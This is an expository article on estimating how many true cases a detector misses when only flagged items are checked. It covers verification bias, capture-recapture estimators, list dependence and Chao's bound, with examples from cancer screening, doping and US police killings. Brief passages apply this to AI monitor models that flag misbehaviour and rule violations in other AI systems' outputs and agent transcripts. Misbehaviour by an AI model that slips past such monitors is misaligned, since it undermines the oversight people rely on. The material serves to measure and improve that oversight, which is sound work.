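# Estimating how many true cases a detector misses when few are ever confirmed

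## Why a miss rate cannot be read off a detector's own results

A detector is any procedure that flags items as suspected cases of something. Anti-doping laboratories flag urine samples, radiologists flag X-ray images, banks run software that flags card payments, and AI companies run monitor models, which flag signs of misbehaviour in another AI system's output. True cases are the items that really have the property sought, whether or not anyone finds out. A detector can err by flagging an item that is not a true case, or by passing one that is. People discover false alarms when they investigate flags and find nothing, but they don't investigate the unflagged items, which include the missed cases.

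A detector's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of true cases it does not flag. Anyone who relies on a detector needs this number to know how much of the problem remains after staff have dealt with every flag. Methods for estimating it come from medicine, ecology, anti-doping and other fields, and all of them need information from outside the detector's own record.

### Truth against flag

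*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) uses an example in which 1,000 people take a screening test and 100 of them have the disease. A table of disease status against test result has four inner cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True case | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
| Not a true case | 90 (false alarms) | 810 (rightly passed) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

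Prevalence is the share of all items that are true cases (100 in 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags (80 in 100, or 80%). The miss rate is the share of true cases it doesn't flag (20%). The false-positive rate is the share of the other items that the detector flags by mistake (90 in 900, or 10%); medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus this rate. Computing any of these rates requires the row totals in the table's right-hand margin, and therefore the total number of true cases.

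A fifth quantity, precision, is the share of flagged items that turn out to be true cases, here 80 in 170, or 47%. It uses only the column of flagged items, so it can be calculated without checking any unflagged ones.

### Partial verification

To fill in the table, someone must apply a trusted check to each item, such as a biopsy, an investigation or a careful reading by an expert. In practice, it is mostly the flagged items that get checked. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call this partial verification and explain why it happens. When doctors use a PET scan to look for spread of oesophageal cancer, they can take tissue from the hotspots on the image, but when the scan is clear they don't know where to take a sample. For suspected clots in the lung, the best check is angiography, an invasive procedure with a risk of serious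 complications, and doctors now consider it unethical to perform it on people at low risk. In many other settings, cost limits which items are checked.

If only the flagged items get the check, the analyst has this much of the table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True case | 80 | ? | ? |
| Not a true case | 90 | ? | ? |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The analyst knows that 830 items went unflagged, but not how many of them are missed cases. Sensitivity therefore can't be calculated, because its denominator is the total number of true cases. Strictly, the false-positive rate can't be calculated either, because its denominator is the total number of innocent items, but this matters less when true cases are rare. Nearly all the unflagged items must then be innocent, so the analyst can count all 830 as innocent and add the 90 false alarms. The resulting rate, 90 divided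 by 920, is close enough to the true rate, 90 divided by 900.

A detector's precision can stay high even when it misses many true cases, so high precision can be falsely reassuring. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labels job postings as remote or not, for use in a statistical comparison of pay. A researcher who read a sample of the postings labelled remote would have found the label almost always right and stopped checking. The errors that distorted the comparison were remote postings that the model had failed to label as remote, which no sample of flagged postings could include.

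Some analysts compute sensitivity anyway, using only the items that were checked. If only flagged items were checked, the result is 80 out of 80, or 100%, as it would be for any detector that caught at least one true case. More often, a few unflagged items are checked too, which makes the error harder to see. In Alonzo's example, doctors check all 170 people who test positive and a tenth of the 830 who test negative. Among those 83, they find 2 of the 20 missed cases. Sensitivity among the people checked is then 80 out of 82, or 98%, while the true value is 80%. The estimate is too high because the checked group includes every caught case but only a tenth of the missed ones.

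If the checked negatives are representative of the rest, the correction is simple. Two missed cases among 83 checked negatives implies 20 among all 830, which brings the estimate back to 80%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983, and it can change an estimate substantially. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain. All of them had a stress echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart under exertion), but only 78 had the angiography that would settle whether they had coronary artery disease. The echocardiogram's sensitivity was 74% when calculated from the checked patients alone and 24% after correction.

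The second number is also somewhat uncertain, because it uses 28 checked patients to represent all 407 who tested negative. If doctors picked those 28 because they looked ill in ways the data don't record, then disease was more common among them than among the other 379, and the correction overstates the misses. Statisticians call the missing results "missing at random" when the decision to check depends only on things the analyst has recorded. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption on the data at hand, because the data lack the information that would refute it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, found 51 statistical methods for studies in which some participants never receive the trusted check. The choice among them depends largely on which assumption about the missing results an analyst is willing to make.

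When nobody checks any unflagged items, even the simple correction has no results to scale up. Kosinski and Barnhart proposed in 2003 that one can still list every answer the data allow. With 80 caught cases and 830 unflagged people of unknown status, the number missed could be anything from 0 to 830, so the sensitivity could be anything from 9% to 100%.

### Detections equal prevalence times sensitivity

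A single equation expresses the difficulty. Take an item at random. The chance that it is a true case and also gets flagged is the chance that it is a true case, multiplied by the chance that the detector flags a true case. Hence

confirmed detections per item = prevalence × sensitivity.

In Alonzo's example, 80 detected cases among 1,000 people is a share of 0.08, which is the prevalence (0.10) times the recall (0.80). Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, calls this share the detection probability and observes that it can still be estimated when only people who test positive get the trusted check, although neither the prevalence nor the recall can. *SCARCE* (2026), a machine-learning paper on rare failures, obtains the same product by multiplying the share of items flagged by the precision.

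Suppose a detector screens 10,000 items and investigators confirm 100 true cases, a detection rate of 1%. Every row of the following table is consistent with these results.

| Prevalence | True cases | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 500 | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 95% |

The top row describes a nearly clean population and a flawless detector. In the bottom row, one item in five is a true case and the detector misses almost all of them. The detector's results alone give no grounds for choosing between the two. For this reason, Sottas, Robinson and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Blood Doping in Samples Collected from Elite Track and Field* (2011), refused to treat the 1% to 2% of doping tests that came back adverse or atypical at the time as the share of athletes who dope. The same ambiguity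 arises with less extreme values. In a table of hypothetical screening results, *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* lists 480 true positives per 1,000 people both for a prevalence of 60% with a sensitivity of 80% and for a prevalence of 80% with a sensitivity of 60%.

The same ambiguity affects trends. If confirmed detections double from one year to the next, true cases may have doubled, the detector may have improved, or both may have changed.

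The equation does support a few firm conclusions. Neither prevalence nor sensitivity can exceed 100%, so each must be at least as large as the detection rate of 1%, though this bound is much less useful for sensitivity. The equation can also be used to compare detectors. If two detectors screen the same items, the prevalence is the same for both and cancels when one detection rate is divided by the other. In Broemeling's hypothetical data on 82 patients, CT scans catch 26 confirmed lung cancers and MRI scans catch 23, so CT is 1.13 times as sensitive as MRI, but the sensitivity of each scan is still unknown. The two scans together found 35 cancers, and 21 patients who were negative on both had no biopsy, so there were between 35 and 56 cancers in total and CT's sensitivity is between 46% and 74%. That range is fairly narrow only because three-quarters of the patients had a biopsy, whereas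 in most screening nearly everyone goes unchecked.

### What "identified" means

Statisticians and economists say that the miss rate in this situation is not identified. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in economics, Lewbel (2018) stresses that identification comes before estimation, because if two different values would produce the same data, no estimator can converge on the right one, however large the sample.

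A shopkeeper who knows only that the day's takings were £600 cannot work out how much the average customer spent. Sixty customers may have spent £10 each, or twenty may have spent £30 each. Recounting the cash or collecting a year of daily totals would not help, but counting the customers on a single day would give that day's average. Similarly, screening another million items with the same detector gives another total of cases found, but not how many true cases there were or what share the detector missed.

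Some assumptions confine a quantity to a range without fixing its value. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) derives such a range for fraud records in which every fraud label is correct but many frauds carry no label. The model assumes that every fraud has the same chance of being labelled, so the labelled share of any group of transactions equals the group's prevalence of fraud times a sensitivity that is the same for all groups. If 60% of transactions in the riskiest group carry a fraud label, the sensitivity must be at least 60% and the miss rate at most 40%, because fraud cannot make up more than 100% of the group. If the analyst also assumes that at least 90% of the group is fraudulent, the sensitivity can be no more than 60/90, or 67%, and the miss rate lies between 33% and 40%. Assuming that the whole group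 is fraudulent fixes the miss rate at exactly 40%. The data are the same in all three cases, so the extra precision comes entirely from what the analyst assumes about the riskiest group.

### Rarity makes a second problem

Even if a trusted check of a random sample of unflagged items has solved the identification problem and the correction is valid, the estimate may be nearly worthless when true cases are rare, because it depends on a handful of them.

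Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy. If 5 of those 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity is 57%. With 2 it is 77%, with 1 it is 87%, and with none it is 100%. Each cancer found among the 40 represents ten among the 400, so one biopsy result can shift the estimate by ten percentage points or more, and chance alone could easily turn 5 into 2. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a test for human papillomavirus, which had 435 participants. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases, but finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

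Reading more unflagged items improves the estimate, but slowly. If 1% of items are true cases and the detector catches half of them, about one unflagged item in 200 is a missed case. An auditor who reads 200 unflagged items has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no missed cases, and would then report that the detector misses nothing.

The problem arises in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which tests scanners that search AI agents' transcripts for rule violations. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends only on how many known violations the scanner is tested on, so adding transcripts without violations doesn't improve it. With 50 known violations and a true sensitivity of 80%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. If one transcript in a thousand contains a violation, someone would have to read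 about 50,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find those 50.

More data of the right kind will solve this second problem, though collecting it takes effort. More output from the same detector will not solve the first.

### Conditional independence and the sources of outside information

Several ways around the identification problem assume that detectors are conditionally independent. Two things are conditionally independent if they are unrelated once some third thing is held fixed. Across a primary school, for example, taller children know more words because they are older. Among children of exactly the same age, height may be unrelated to vocabulary, in which case the two are independent conditional on age.

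The independence assumption is that among true cases, and separately among the rest, one detector's result doesn't help predict the other's. Two good detectors will often agree across all items because both respond to true cases, and this agreement doesn't violate the assumption. Under the assumption, if one detector flags 50% of true cases and the other flags 40%, they should overlap on 20% of true cases. When some true cases are easy for both detectors and others are hard for both, the overlap will be higher than 20% and the assumption fails.

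One source of outside information is a second detector run on the same items. The overlap between the cases each detector catches can help estimate how many both missed, a method called capture-recapture. Another source is a separate estimate of prevalence, such as one from a survey. Dividing the share of items that are confirmed cases by the prevalence gives the sensitivity, so if 1% of items are confirmed cases and 10% are true cases, the sensitivity is 10%. Investigators can also create a known number of true cases, plant them among the items, and count how many the detector flags.

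The remaining source is a check on items the detector passed, either immediately on a sample or later, when missed cases become apparent. Cancer screening programmes use the later check, counting cancers that appear after a negative test as misses. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* notes that this count depends on when people notice symptoms and how long they wait for a diagnostic appointment, so a missed cancer is counted late or not at all.

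## Two detectors: estimating misses from their overlap

Ecologists who count wild animals face a similar difficulty, because the animals they fail to catch leave no record. In 1896 the Danish biologist C.G. Johannes Petersen used marked fish to estimate the size of a plaice population, and in 1930 Frederick Lincoln described a closely related method. The method needs two catches. Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 80 fish and finds marks on 40 of them. If marked and unmarked fish are equally likely to enter the second net, the share of marked fish in the catch should be close to their share in the lake. Half of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are about half of the population, and the lake holds about 200 fish.

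### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

Two detectors can take the place of the two nets. Detectors A and B screen the same items, and investigators confirm n1 true cases among A's flags and n2 among B's, of which m are on both lists. B's confirmed cases then serve as a sample of true cases on which to test A. A caught m of these n2 cases, so the estimate of A's sensitivity is m/n2. By the same reasoning, the estimate of B's sensitivity is m/n1. If A's n1 cases are a share m/n2 of all true cases, the total is

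N = n1 × n2 / m.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. With the numbers from the lake, the true cases divide as follows.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A misses | 40 | ? | ? |
| Total | 80 | ? | ? |

A's estimated sensitivity is 40/80, or 50%, and B's is 40/100, or 40%. The estimated total is 200. The two detectors found 140 different cases between them, leaving about 60 that neither found. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of disease notification in Belgium, calculates the missed cases directly by multiplying the two "one detector only" cells and dividing by the overlap. Here, that gives 60 × 40 / 40 = 60.

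With one detector, the number of confirmed cases is the product of two unknowns, the number of true cases N and the detector's sensitivity. A second detector adds one unknown, its own sensitivity, but two counts, the cases it confirms and the cases both detectors confirm. If detectors A and B are independent among true cases, then A's count n1 is N times A's sensitivity, B's count n2 is N times B's sensitivity, and the overlap m is N times the product of the two sensitivities. The three counts therefore determine the three unknowns.

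### The ratio of the two sensitivities

Estimating the ratio of the two sensitivities doesn't require the detectors to be independent. As in the comparison of CT and MRI scans, the unknown total cancels, which leaves n1/n2. In the example, A is 1.25 times as sensitive as B, apart from chance variation. The calculation doesn't use the overlap, so nobody has to match cases between the lists. It does require that both detectors screened the same population and that every case on each list is real.

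The same ratio of sensitivities can go with very different miss rates. If the 140 cases found are all there are, A's sensitivity is 71% and B's is 57%, so A's miss rate is about two-thirds of B's. If there are 10,000 true cases, the sensitivities are 1% and 0.8%, and the miss rates are practically equal. The ratio is 1.25 both times. Because there are at least 140 true cases, A's sensitivity cannot exceed 71%, however the detectors depend on each other.

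### Small counts

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, because a chance shortfall of a few shared cases raises the estimate more than an equal surplus lowers it. In 1951 Douglas Chapman proposed a version with less bias:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

For lists of 100 and 80 cases with 40 shared, Chapman's estimator gives 198.5 instead of 200, a trivial change. For lists of 10 and 8 with 4 shared, it gives 18.8 instead of 20.

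If no case is on both lists, the Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by zero. Chapman's formula still gives an estimate, which is 98 for lists of 10 and 8, but this comes mostly from the 1s it adds to each count. If the lists are independent, two lists of these sizes have about a 41% chance of sharing nothing when there are 98 true cases and a 92% chance when there are 1,000. An empty overlap therefore sets no upper limit on the total. Chapman's estimate is always biased towards too low a total, and *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) gives conditions under which that bias is at most one case. The main condition is that the expected overlap, n1 × n2 / N, must exceed the natural logarithm of N, the true total. For 1,000 true cases, that means about seven shared cases.

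Confidence intervals also become unreliable when counts are small. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a standard formula for a 95% interval around Chapman's estimate. When the lists contain 100 and 80 cases and share 40, the interval runs from 166 to 231. When they contain 10 and 8 cases and share 4, it runs from 11 to 27, so its lower limit is below the 14 different cases already on the lists.

The formula fails when A has caught every case on B's list. The estimated total is then n1, A's estimated miss rate is zero, and the interval has no width. That certainty is unwarranted if B's list contains only ten cases. If A's true miss rate were 26%, its chance of catching all ten would be 0.74^10, or about 5%. A higher miss rate would make that result less likely, so 26% is the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on A's miss rate. For n cases without a miss, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

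| Cases on B's list, all caught by A | Upper limit on A's miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss among ten raises the limit from 26% to 39%. These limits matter whenever the comparison list is short, as it may be when a company compares a monitor's flags with employees' own reports, which OpenAI has done. The limits account only for chance error and assume that B's cases are a fair sample of all true cases, which a longer list does not ensure.

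### How each assumption can fail

Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015), in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, apply the method to killings by US police and list its assumptions: the population is fixed, the analyst can match cases correctly between lists, the lists contain no spurious cases, inclusion on one list is independent of inclusion on the other, and all cases are equally likely to be included. Studies don't always check these assumptions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine capture-recapture studies, eight of which compared French hospital records with only one other source. For some of the nine, it lists no check of any assumption.

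The next table shows how several of these failures affect the earlier example. The true total is 200 and A's true sensitivity is 50% throughout.

| What goes wrong | n1 | n2 | m | Estimated total | A's estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | 40 | 200 | 50% |
| Detectors tend to catch the same cases | 100 | 80 | 60 | 133 | 75% |
| Detectors tend to catch different cases | 100 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 25% |
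| Analyst overlooks 10 true matches | 100 | 80 | 30 | 267 | 38% |
| Analyst makes 10 false matches | 100 | 80 | 50 | 160 | 63% |
| A's list includes 20 false alarms | 120 | 80 | 40 | 240 | 50% |
| B's list includes 20 false alarms | 100 | 100 | 40 | 250 | 40% |
| Both lists include the same 20 false alarms | 120 | 100 | 60 | 200 | 60% |

**Independence.** If a case on A's list is more likely than other cases to be on B's list, the dependence is positive. The overlap is then too large, so the estimated total is too low and both detectors look better than they are. Negative dependence has the opposite effect. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) describes how both arise when several organisations record killings in a conflict. Police and municipal social workers both hear from communities that trust the government and miss communities that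 don't, which makes the dependence positive. Groups that work in different regions, or draw on rival political parties, record different deaths, which makes it negative. In Lum and Ball's experience, most dependence is positive, and *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports the same tendency in public health and demography.

An analyst cannot detect either kind of dependence from the two lists alone. The lists give three counts, but a model that allows for dependence has four unknowns. Any overlap is compatible with independence for some total number of cases, so the analyst needs either knowledge about the detectors or another list. Models for three or more detectors can estimate some forms of dependence from the additional overlaps.

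Both detectors should search the same fixed set of cases. If new cases appear after A has finished and B catches some of them, B's list grows but the overlap doesn't, so A's estimated sensitivity falls even though A could not have caught them. Cases that disappear before B starts lower B's estimated sensitivity in the same way. If cases both appear and disappear, the estimated total is larger than the true number at either time. Running both detectors on the same stored items, such as frozen samples or saved records, avoids the problem.

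**Correct matching.** Overlooked matches shrink the overlap, which makes the detectors seem to miss more cases than they do. False matches have the opposite effect. Matching is easy when both detectors flag numbered items, but much harder when two organisations write separate accounts of the same event. Banks and colleagues had no shared names or identity numbers for the people killed. They considered two records for a match only if the police agency, sex and year agreed, then scored each pair on date, age and race. These scores left many matches uncertain, so they repeated the linking 1,000 times, choosing randomly among the candidates, to include that uncertainty in the final margin of error.

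**No false alarms.** A false alarm on only one list raises the estimated total, since it lengthens that list without adding to the overlap. It also lowers the other detector's estimated sensitivity, because that detector appears to have missed a case. False alarms on both lists enlarge the overlap, so they can make both detectors look more sensitive. In the last row of the table, the errors happen to cancel in the total but not in A's sensitivity. n1 and n2 should therefore count confirmed cases, not raw flags. But a true case that investigators cannot confirm then appears on neither list, so the estimate covers only the cases they could have confirmed.

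### Easy cases and hard cases

If cases are not equally catchable, two detectors' results can be dependent even when neither detector affects the other. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 true cases are easy, and each detector catches any one of them with probability 0.9. The other 500 are hard, and each detector catches any one of them with probability 0.1. For any given case, whether detector A catches it does not affect whether detector B does. The expected counts are:

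| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| On A's list | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| On B's list | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| On both lists | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| On neither list | 5 | 405 | 410 |
| Lincoln-Petersen total | 500 | 500 | 610 |

An analyst who sees only the last column divides 410 by 500 and concludes that each detector has a sensitivity of 82%, when the true figure is 50%. The analyst also estimates that both detectors missed about 20 cases, but they missed 410. The error arises because B's list is mostly easy cases, and A performs well on those. Ten times as many items would multiply every count by ten, which would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate at 82%.

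The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let each true case have its own probability of being caught by A and its own probability of being caught by B. Then, in expectation,

A's estimated sensitivity = A's true sensitivity + (covariance of the two probabilities) / B's true sensitivity.

The covariance is positive when cases that are easy for A tend to be easy for B. In the example it is 0.16, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 0.32, the gap between 50% and 82%. Unequal catchability does not always bias the estimate. If A catches every case with probability 0.5, while half the cases are still easy for B and half are hard, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right. If the cases that are easy for A are hard for B, and vice versa, the overlap falls to 90 and A's estimated sensitivity to 18%.

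When the analyst can tell easy cases from hard ones, the remedy is to estimate each group separately and add the results. The first two columns of the table give 500 and 500, which add up to the correct total. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses a similar example of two equally populous regions, in which the lists are independent within each region but not in the two combined. This approach requires a recorded characteristic that separates the groups, and the hard group's estimate then depends on very few shared cases, five in this example. The separate estimates also leave out cases that neither detector can catch. If there were another 1,000 true cases with a detection probability of zero, both lists would be unchanged, but each detector's true sensitivity would be 25%.

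### Killings by US police

Every police killing leaves a body and usually some paperwork, but for years no official system in the United States recorded them all. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty, 2015) compared two government lists for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. The Arrest-Related Deaths programme, run by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, had 3,620 killings, and the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports had 3,385. The lists shared 1,681 killings and together contained 5,324 different ones.

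The plain Lincoln-Petersen calculation gives a total of about 7,290. The official estimate was higher, at 7,427, because the analysts estimated the total separately for groups defined by age and race, then added the results. That estimate implies that the Bureau's list covered 49% of killings and the FBI's 46%, and that 2,103 killings, 28% of the total, were on neither. The Bureau treated 7,427 as a lower bound because its calculation assumed that police agencies absent from both lists had no killings. If those agencies resembled the ones that did report, the total would be 9,937.

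Researchers disagreed about whether the two lists were independent. Banks and colleagues reasoned that reporting a death to one system might make a report to the other either more or less likely, and expected little bias either way. Lum and Ball, of the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, expected positive dependence because of how the lists were compiled. In 26 states the Bureau's programme found killings only through the media, and a death prominent enough for the newspapers was probably also more likely to reach the FBI's list. This is the same heterogeneity as in the example of easy and hard cases, with publicity making a death easy to detect. The separate estimates by age and race could not remove it, and they gave only 137 more unrecorded killings than the plain calculation.

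To see how much this mattered, Lum and Ball borrowed estimates of dependence from data on homicides in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria. Each country had three to five lists, enough to estimate how strongly pairs of lists depended on each other. In each country, between 68% and 93% of the pairs showed positive dependence. They measured its strength with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a case on the first list is also on the second, divided by the odds that a case not on the first list is on the second. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. The number of cases on neither list is the estimate under independence multiplied by the odds ratio, so an error in the assumed odds ratio causes a proportional error in the estimated number of cases both detectors missed.

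If the two American government lists depend on each other as strongly as lists from the five countries do, the US total is roughly 10,000, and the share of killings on neither list rises from 28% to 47%. By the formula above, that corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4. The correction is only as good as this assumption, but given how the lists were compiled, it is more plausible than an odds ratio of exactly 1.

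The effect of dependence is much smaller when one detector finds nearly everything. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, studied killings in 2015 using death certificates and The Counted, a database that the *Guardian* built mainly from news reports. They first removed deaths that met only the newspaper's wider definition, and three people injured in 2015 who died the following year. Of the remaining deaths, 599 were only in The Counted, 36 were only in the death-certificate data and 487 were in both. They estimated that another 44 were in neither, for a total of 1,166. The estimated sensitivity was 93% for The Counted and 45% for the death certificates. The ratio of about two between these sensitivities does not depend on assuming that the sources are independent. Nor does the conclusion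 that the death certificates missed more than half of the killings, since they contained only 523 of the 1,122 that were on at least one list.

Feldman and colleagues also tested the effect of dependence and got what they called a maximum plausible total of 1,233. They used a value of 0.93, which they describe as the highest correlation that Lum and Ball reported, for Syria. In Lum and Ball's tables, however, 0.93 is the share of list pairs from Kosovo that showed positive dependence, not a measure of its strength. Used as the logarithm of an odds ratio, 0.93 gives an odds ratio of about 2.5, close to the one implied by Lum and Ball's typical result. So 1,233 is a reasonable central scenario, but it isn't a maximum. It is still only 6% more than 1,166. A similar odds ratio added more than a third to the earlier estimate because the two government lists had each missed about half of the killings.

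No complete count exists for 2003 to 2011, so nobody can check the earlier estimates directly. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16*, by Banks, Ruddle and colleagues, provides a partial comparison. They searched news reports, then asked police agencies, medical examiners and coroners to confirm deaths and add any that were missing. They found 425 arrest-related deaths from June to August 2015, of which 64% were homicides, a rate of about 1,090 homicides a year. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate averaged 928 a year over the earlier period and was about 1,000 for 2011, while Lum and Ball's correction implies about 1,250. The newer figure is higher than the Lincoln-Petersen estimates, which assume independence, as positive dependence would predict, but the number of killings may also have changed. It is close to the 1,166 that Feldman and colleagues estimated for 2015, but this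 is weaker support than it seems because the Bureau consulted the *Guardian*'s list in its own search.

### One detector that catches the same offender twice

When the true cases are people, a single detector can sometimes supply its own overlap by catching the same person more than once. In *Beyond the Register*, Karsdorp, Kestemont and de Koster (2024) studied a police prison in Brussels whose register for 1879–1880 records 6,016 people under arrest, of whom 4,704 appear once and 851 twice. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of people never caught. It squares the number who appear once and divides the result by twice the number who appear twice, which gives about 13,000 here.

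The formula gives a minimum because some offenders were easier to arrest than others. Those offenders are overrepresented among repeat arrests, just as easily detected cases are in the overlap between two lists. The register also shows that the interval between arrests tended to shorten as a person's arrests accumulated, possibly because the police lost patience with people they knew. An arrest that makes the next one more likely has the same effect as positive dependence between two detectors, and makes the estimate of offenders never arrested too low.

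## Three or more detectors: what the extra overlaps add

With three detectors, A, B and C, a true case can have any of eight capture patterns. Each pattern is three digits, in the order A, B, C, where 1 means a catch and 0 means a miss. For example, n110 is the number of cases that A and B caught but C missed, and n001 is the number that only C caught. Investigators can observe seven of these counts. The eighth, n000, is the number of cases that all three detectors missed.

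Two detectors give only three counts, which are too few to tell whether the detectors are independent. Adding a third detector raises the number to seven, enough to estimate some of the dependence.

### Log-linear models

The usual method is a log-linear model, which the statistician Stephen Fienberg applied to this problem in 1972. It builds the logarithm of the expected count in each pattern from separate terms:

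log(expected count) = baseline + A + B + C + AB + AC + BC + ABC.

The baseline applies to every pattern, but any other term applies only if all the detectors in its name caught the case. For n110, the sum is baseline + A + B + AB. The AB term measures how strongly A's and B's results depend on each other among the cases C missed, and its exponential is their odds ratio in those cases. The ABC term measures how much that dependence differs between the cases C caught and the cases it missed.

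Seven counts cannot determine eight terms. Adding detectors doesn't help, because K detectors give 2^K terms and 2^K − 1 counts, as Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, point out. The standard solution is to assume that the highest term is zero. With three detectors, this means that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among the cases C caught as among the cases C missed:

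n111 × n001 / (n101 × n011) = n110 × n000 / (n100 × n010).

Solving for the missed cases gives

n000 = n111 × n100 × n010 × n001 / (n110 × n101 × n011).

Analysts often drop some of the pair terms as well. The model then has fewer terms than there are counts, so they can test it against the data, and its estimates vary less from sample to sample. However, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) warn in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that the estimate can be wrong by any amount if the dropped terms are not really zero. Analysts cannot test the assumption that the ABC term is zero, because a model with the other seven terms reproduces any seven counts exactly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the assumption is right. Fienberg recognised this in 1972, when he wrote that the model for the observed cases had to describe the unobserved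 ones too, and that "we have no way of checking this assumption".

### Two populations of easy and hard cases

In the earlier example with 500 easy and 500 hard cases, two detectors together missed 410 cases, but the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the number missed was 20. Suppose we add a third detector, and each of the three catches any easy case with probability 0.9. The table gives the expected counts for two versions of the hard cases.

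| Cases caught by | Hard cases caught with probability 0.1 | Hard cases caught with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All three detectors | 365 | 364.5 |
| A and B only (likewise A and C, B and C) | 45 | 40.5 |
| A only (likewise B, C) | 45 | 9.4 |
| None, true number | 365 | 486 |
| None, by the formula | 365 | 5 |

With a probability of 0.1, the third detector helps a great deal. An analyst who assumed all three were independent would estimate only 7 missed cases. But that model predicts that all three detectors catch about 303 cases and A alone catches 24, while the actual counts are 365 and 45. The mismatch shows that the detectors are not independent. Adding the pair terms raises the estimate to 365 missed cases, which is correct.

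When the probability is 0.01, the same formula leaves out nearly all of the 486 unseen cases. The analyst would estimate A's sensitivity as 88%, when it is 45.5%. The model fits these counts perfectly too, and a larger sample would not reveal the error.

The formula fails here because C's catches are nearly all easy cases. Among the cases C caught, A and B are almost independent, with an odds ratio of 2.1. The cases C missed are a mixture of 50 easy ones and 495 hard ones, so A and B agree much more often than they would by chance. Their odds ratio there is 223, but the formula assumes it is also 2.1. The two odds ratios are equal in the other population only because each detector catches easy cases with probability 0.9 and misses hard cases with the same probability, so as many cases escape all three detectors as are caught by all three. An analyst has no reason to expect this symmetry in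 real cases.

### Chao's lower limit

Anne Chao's formula, which gave the minimum number of uncaught offenders in Brussels, doesn't require an assumption about how catchability varies. For a fixed number of detectors t, it can be derived in a few steps. Let each true case have its own probability p of being caught by any one detector, and let f0, f1 and f2 be the expected numbers of cases caught by none, by exactly one and by exactly two. Summing over all true cases,

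f0 = Σ (1 − p)^t

f1 = t × Σ p(1 − p)^(t − 1)

f2 = (t(t − 1)/2) × Σ p²(1 − p)^(t − 2).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that for any paired numbers x and y, (Σxy)² is at most Σx² × Σy². Let x = (1 − p)^(t/2) and y = p(1 − p)^(t/2 − 1). Then Σx² is f0, Σy² is 2f2/(t(t − 1)), and Σxy is f1/t, so

(f1/t)² ≤ f0 × 2f2/(t(t − 1)).

Rearranging gives

f0 ≥ ((t − 1)/t) × f1²/(2f2).

The two sides are equal if every case has the same p. The limit still holds when cases differ, but the more they differ, the further it can fall below the true number. In the table's population where hard cases have p = 0.1, f1 and f2 are both 135, so the limit is 45 missed cases, while the true number is 365. Where hard cases have p = 0.01, the limit is about 2 and the true number is 486.

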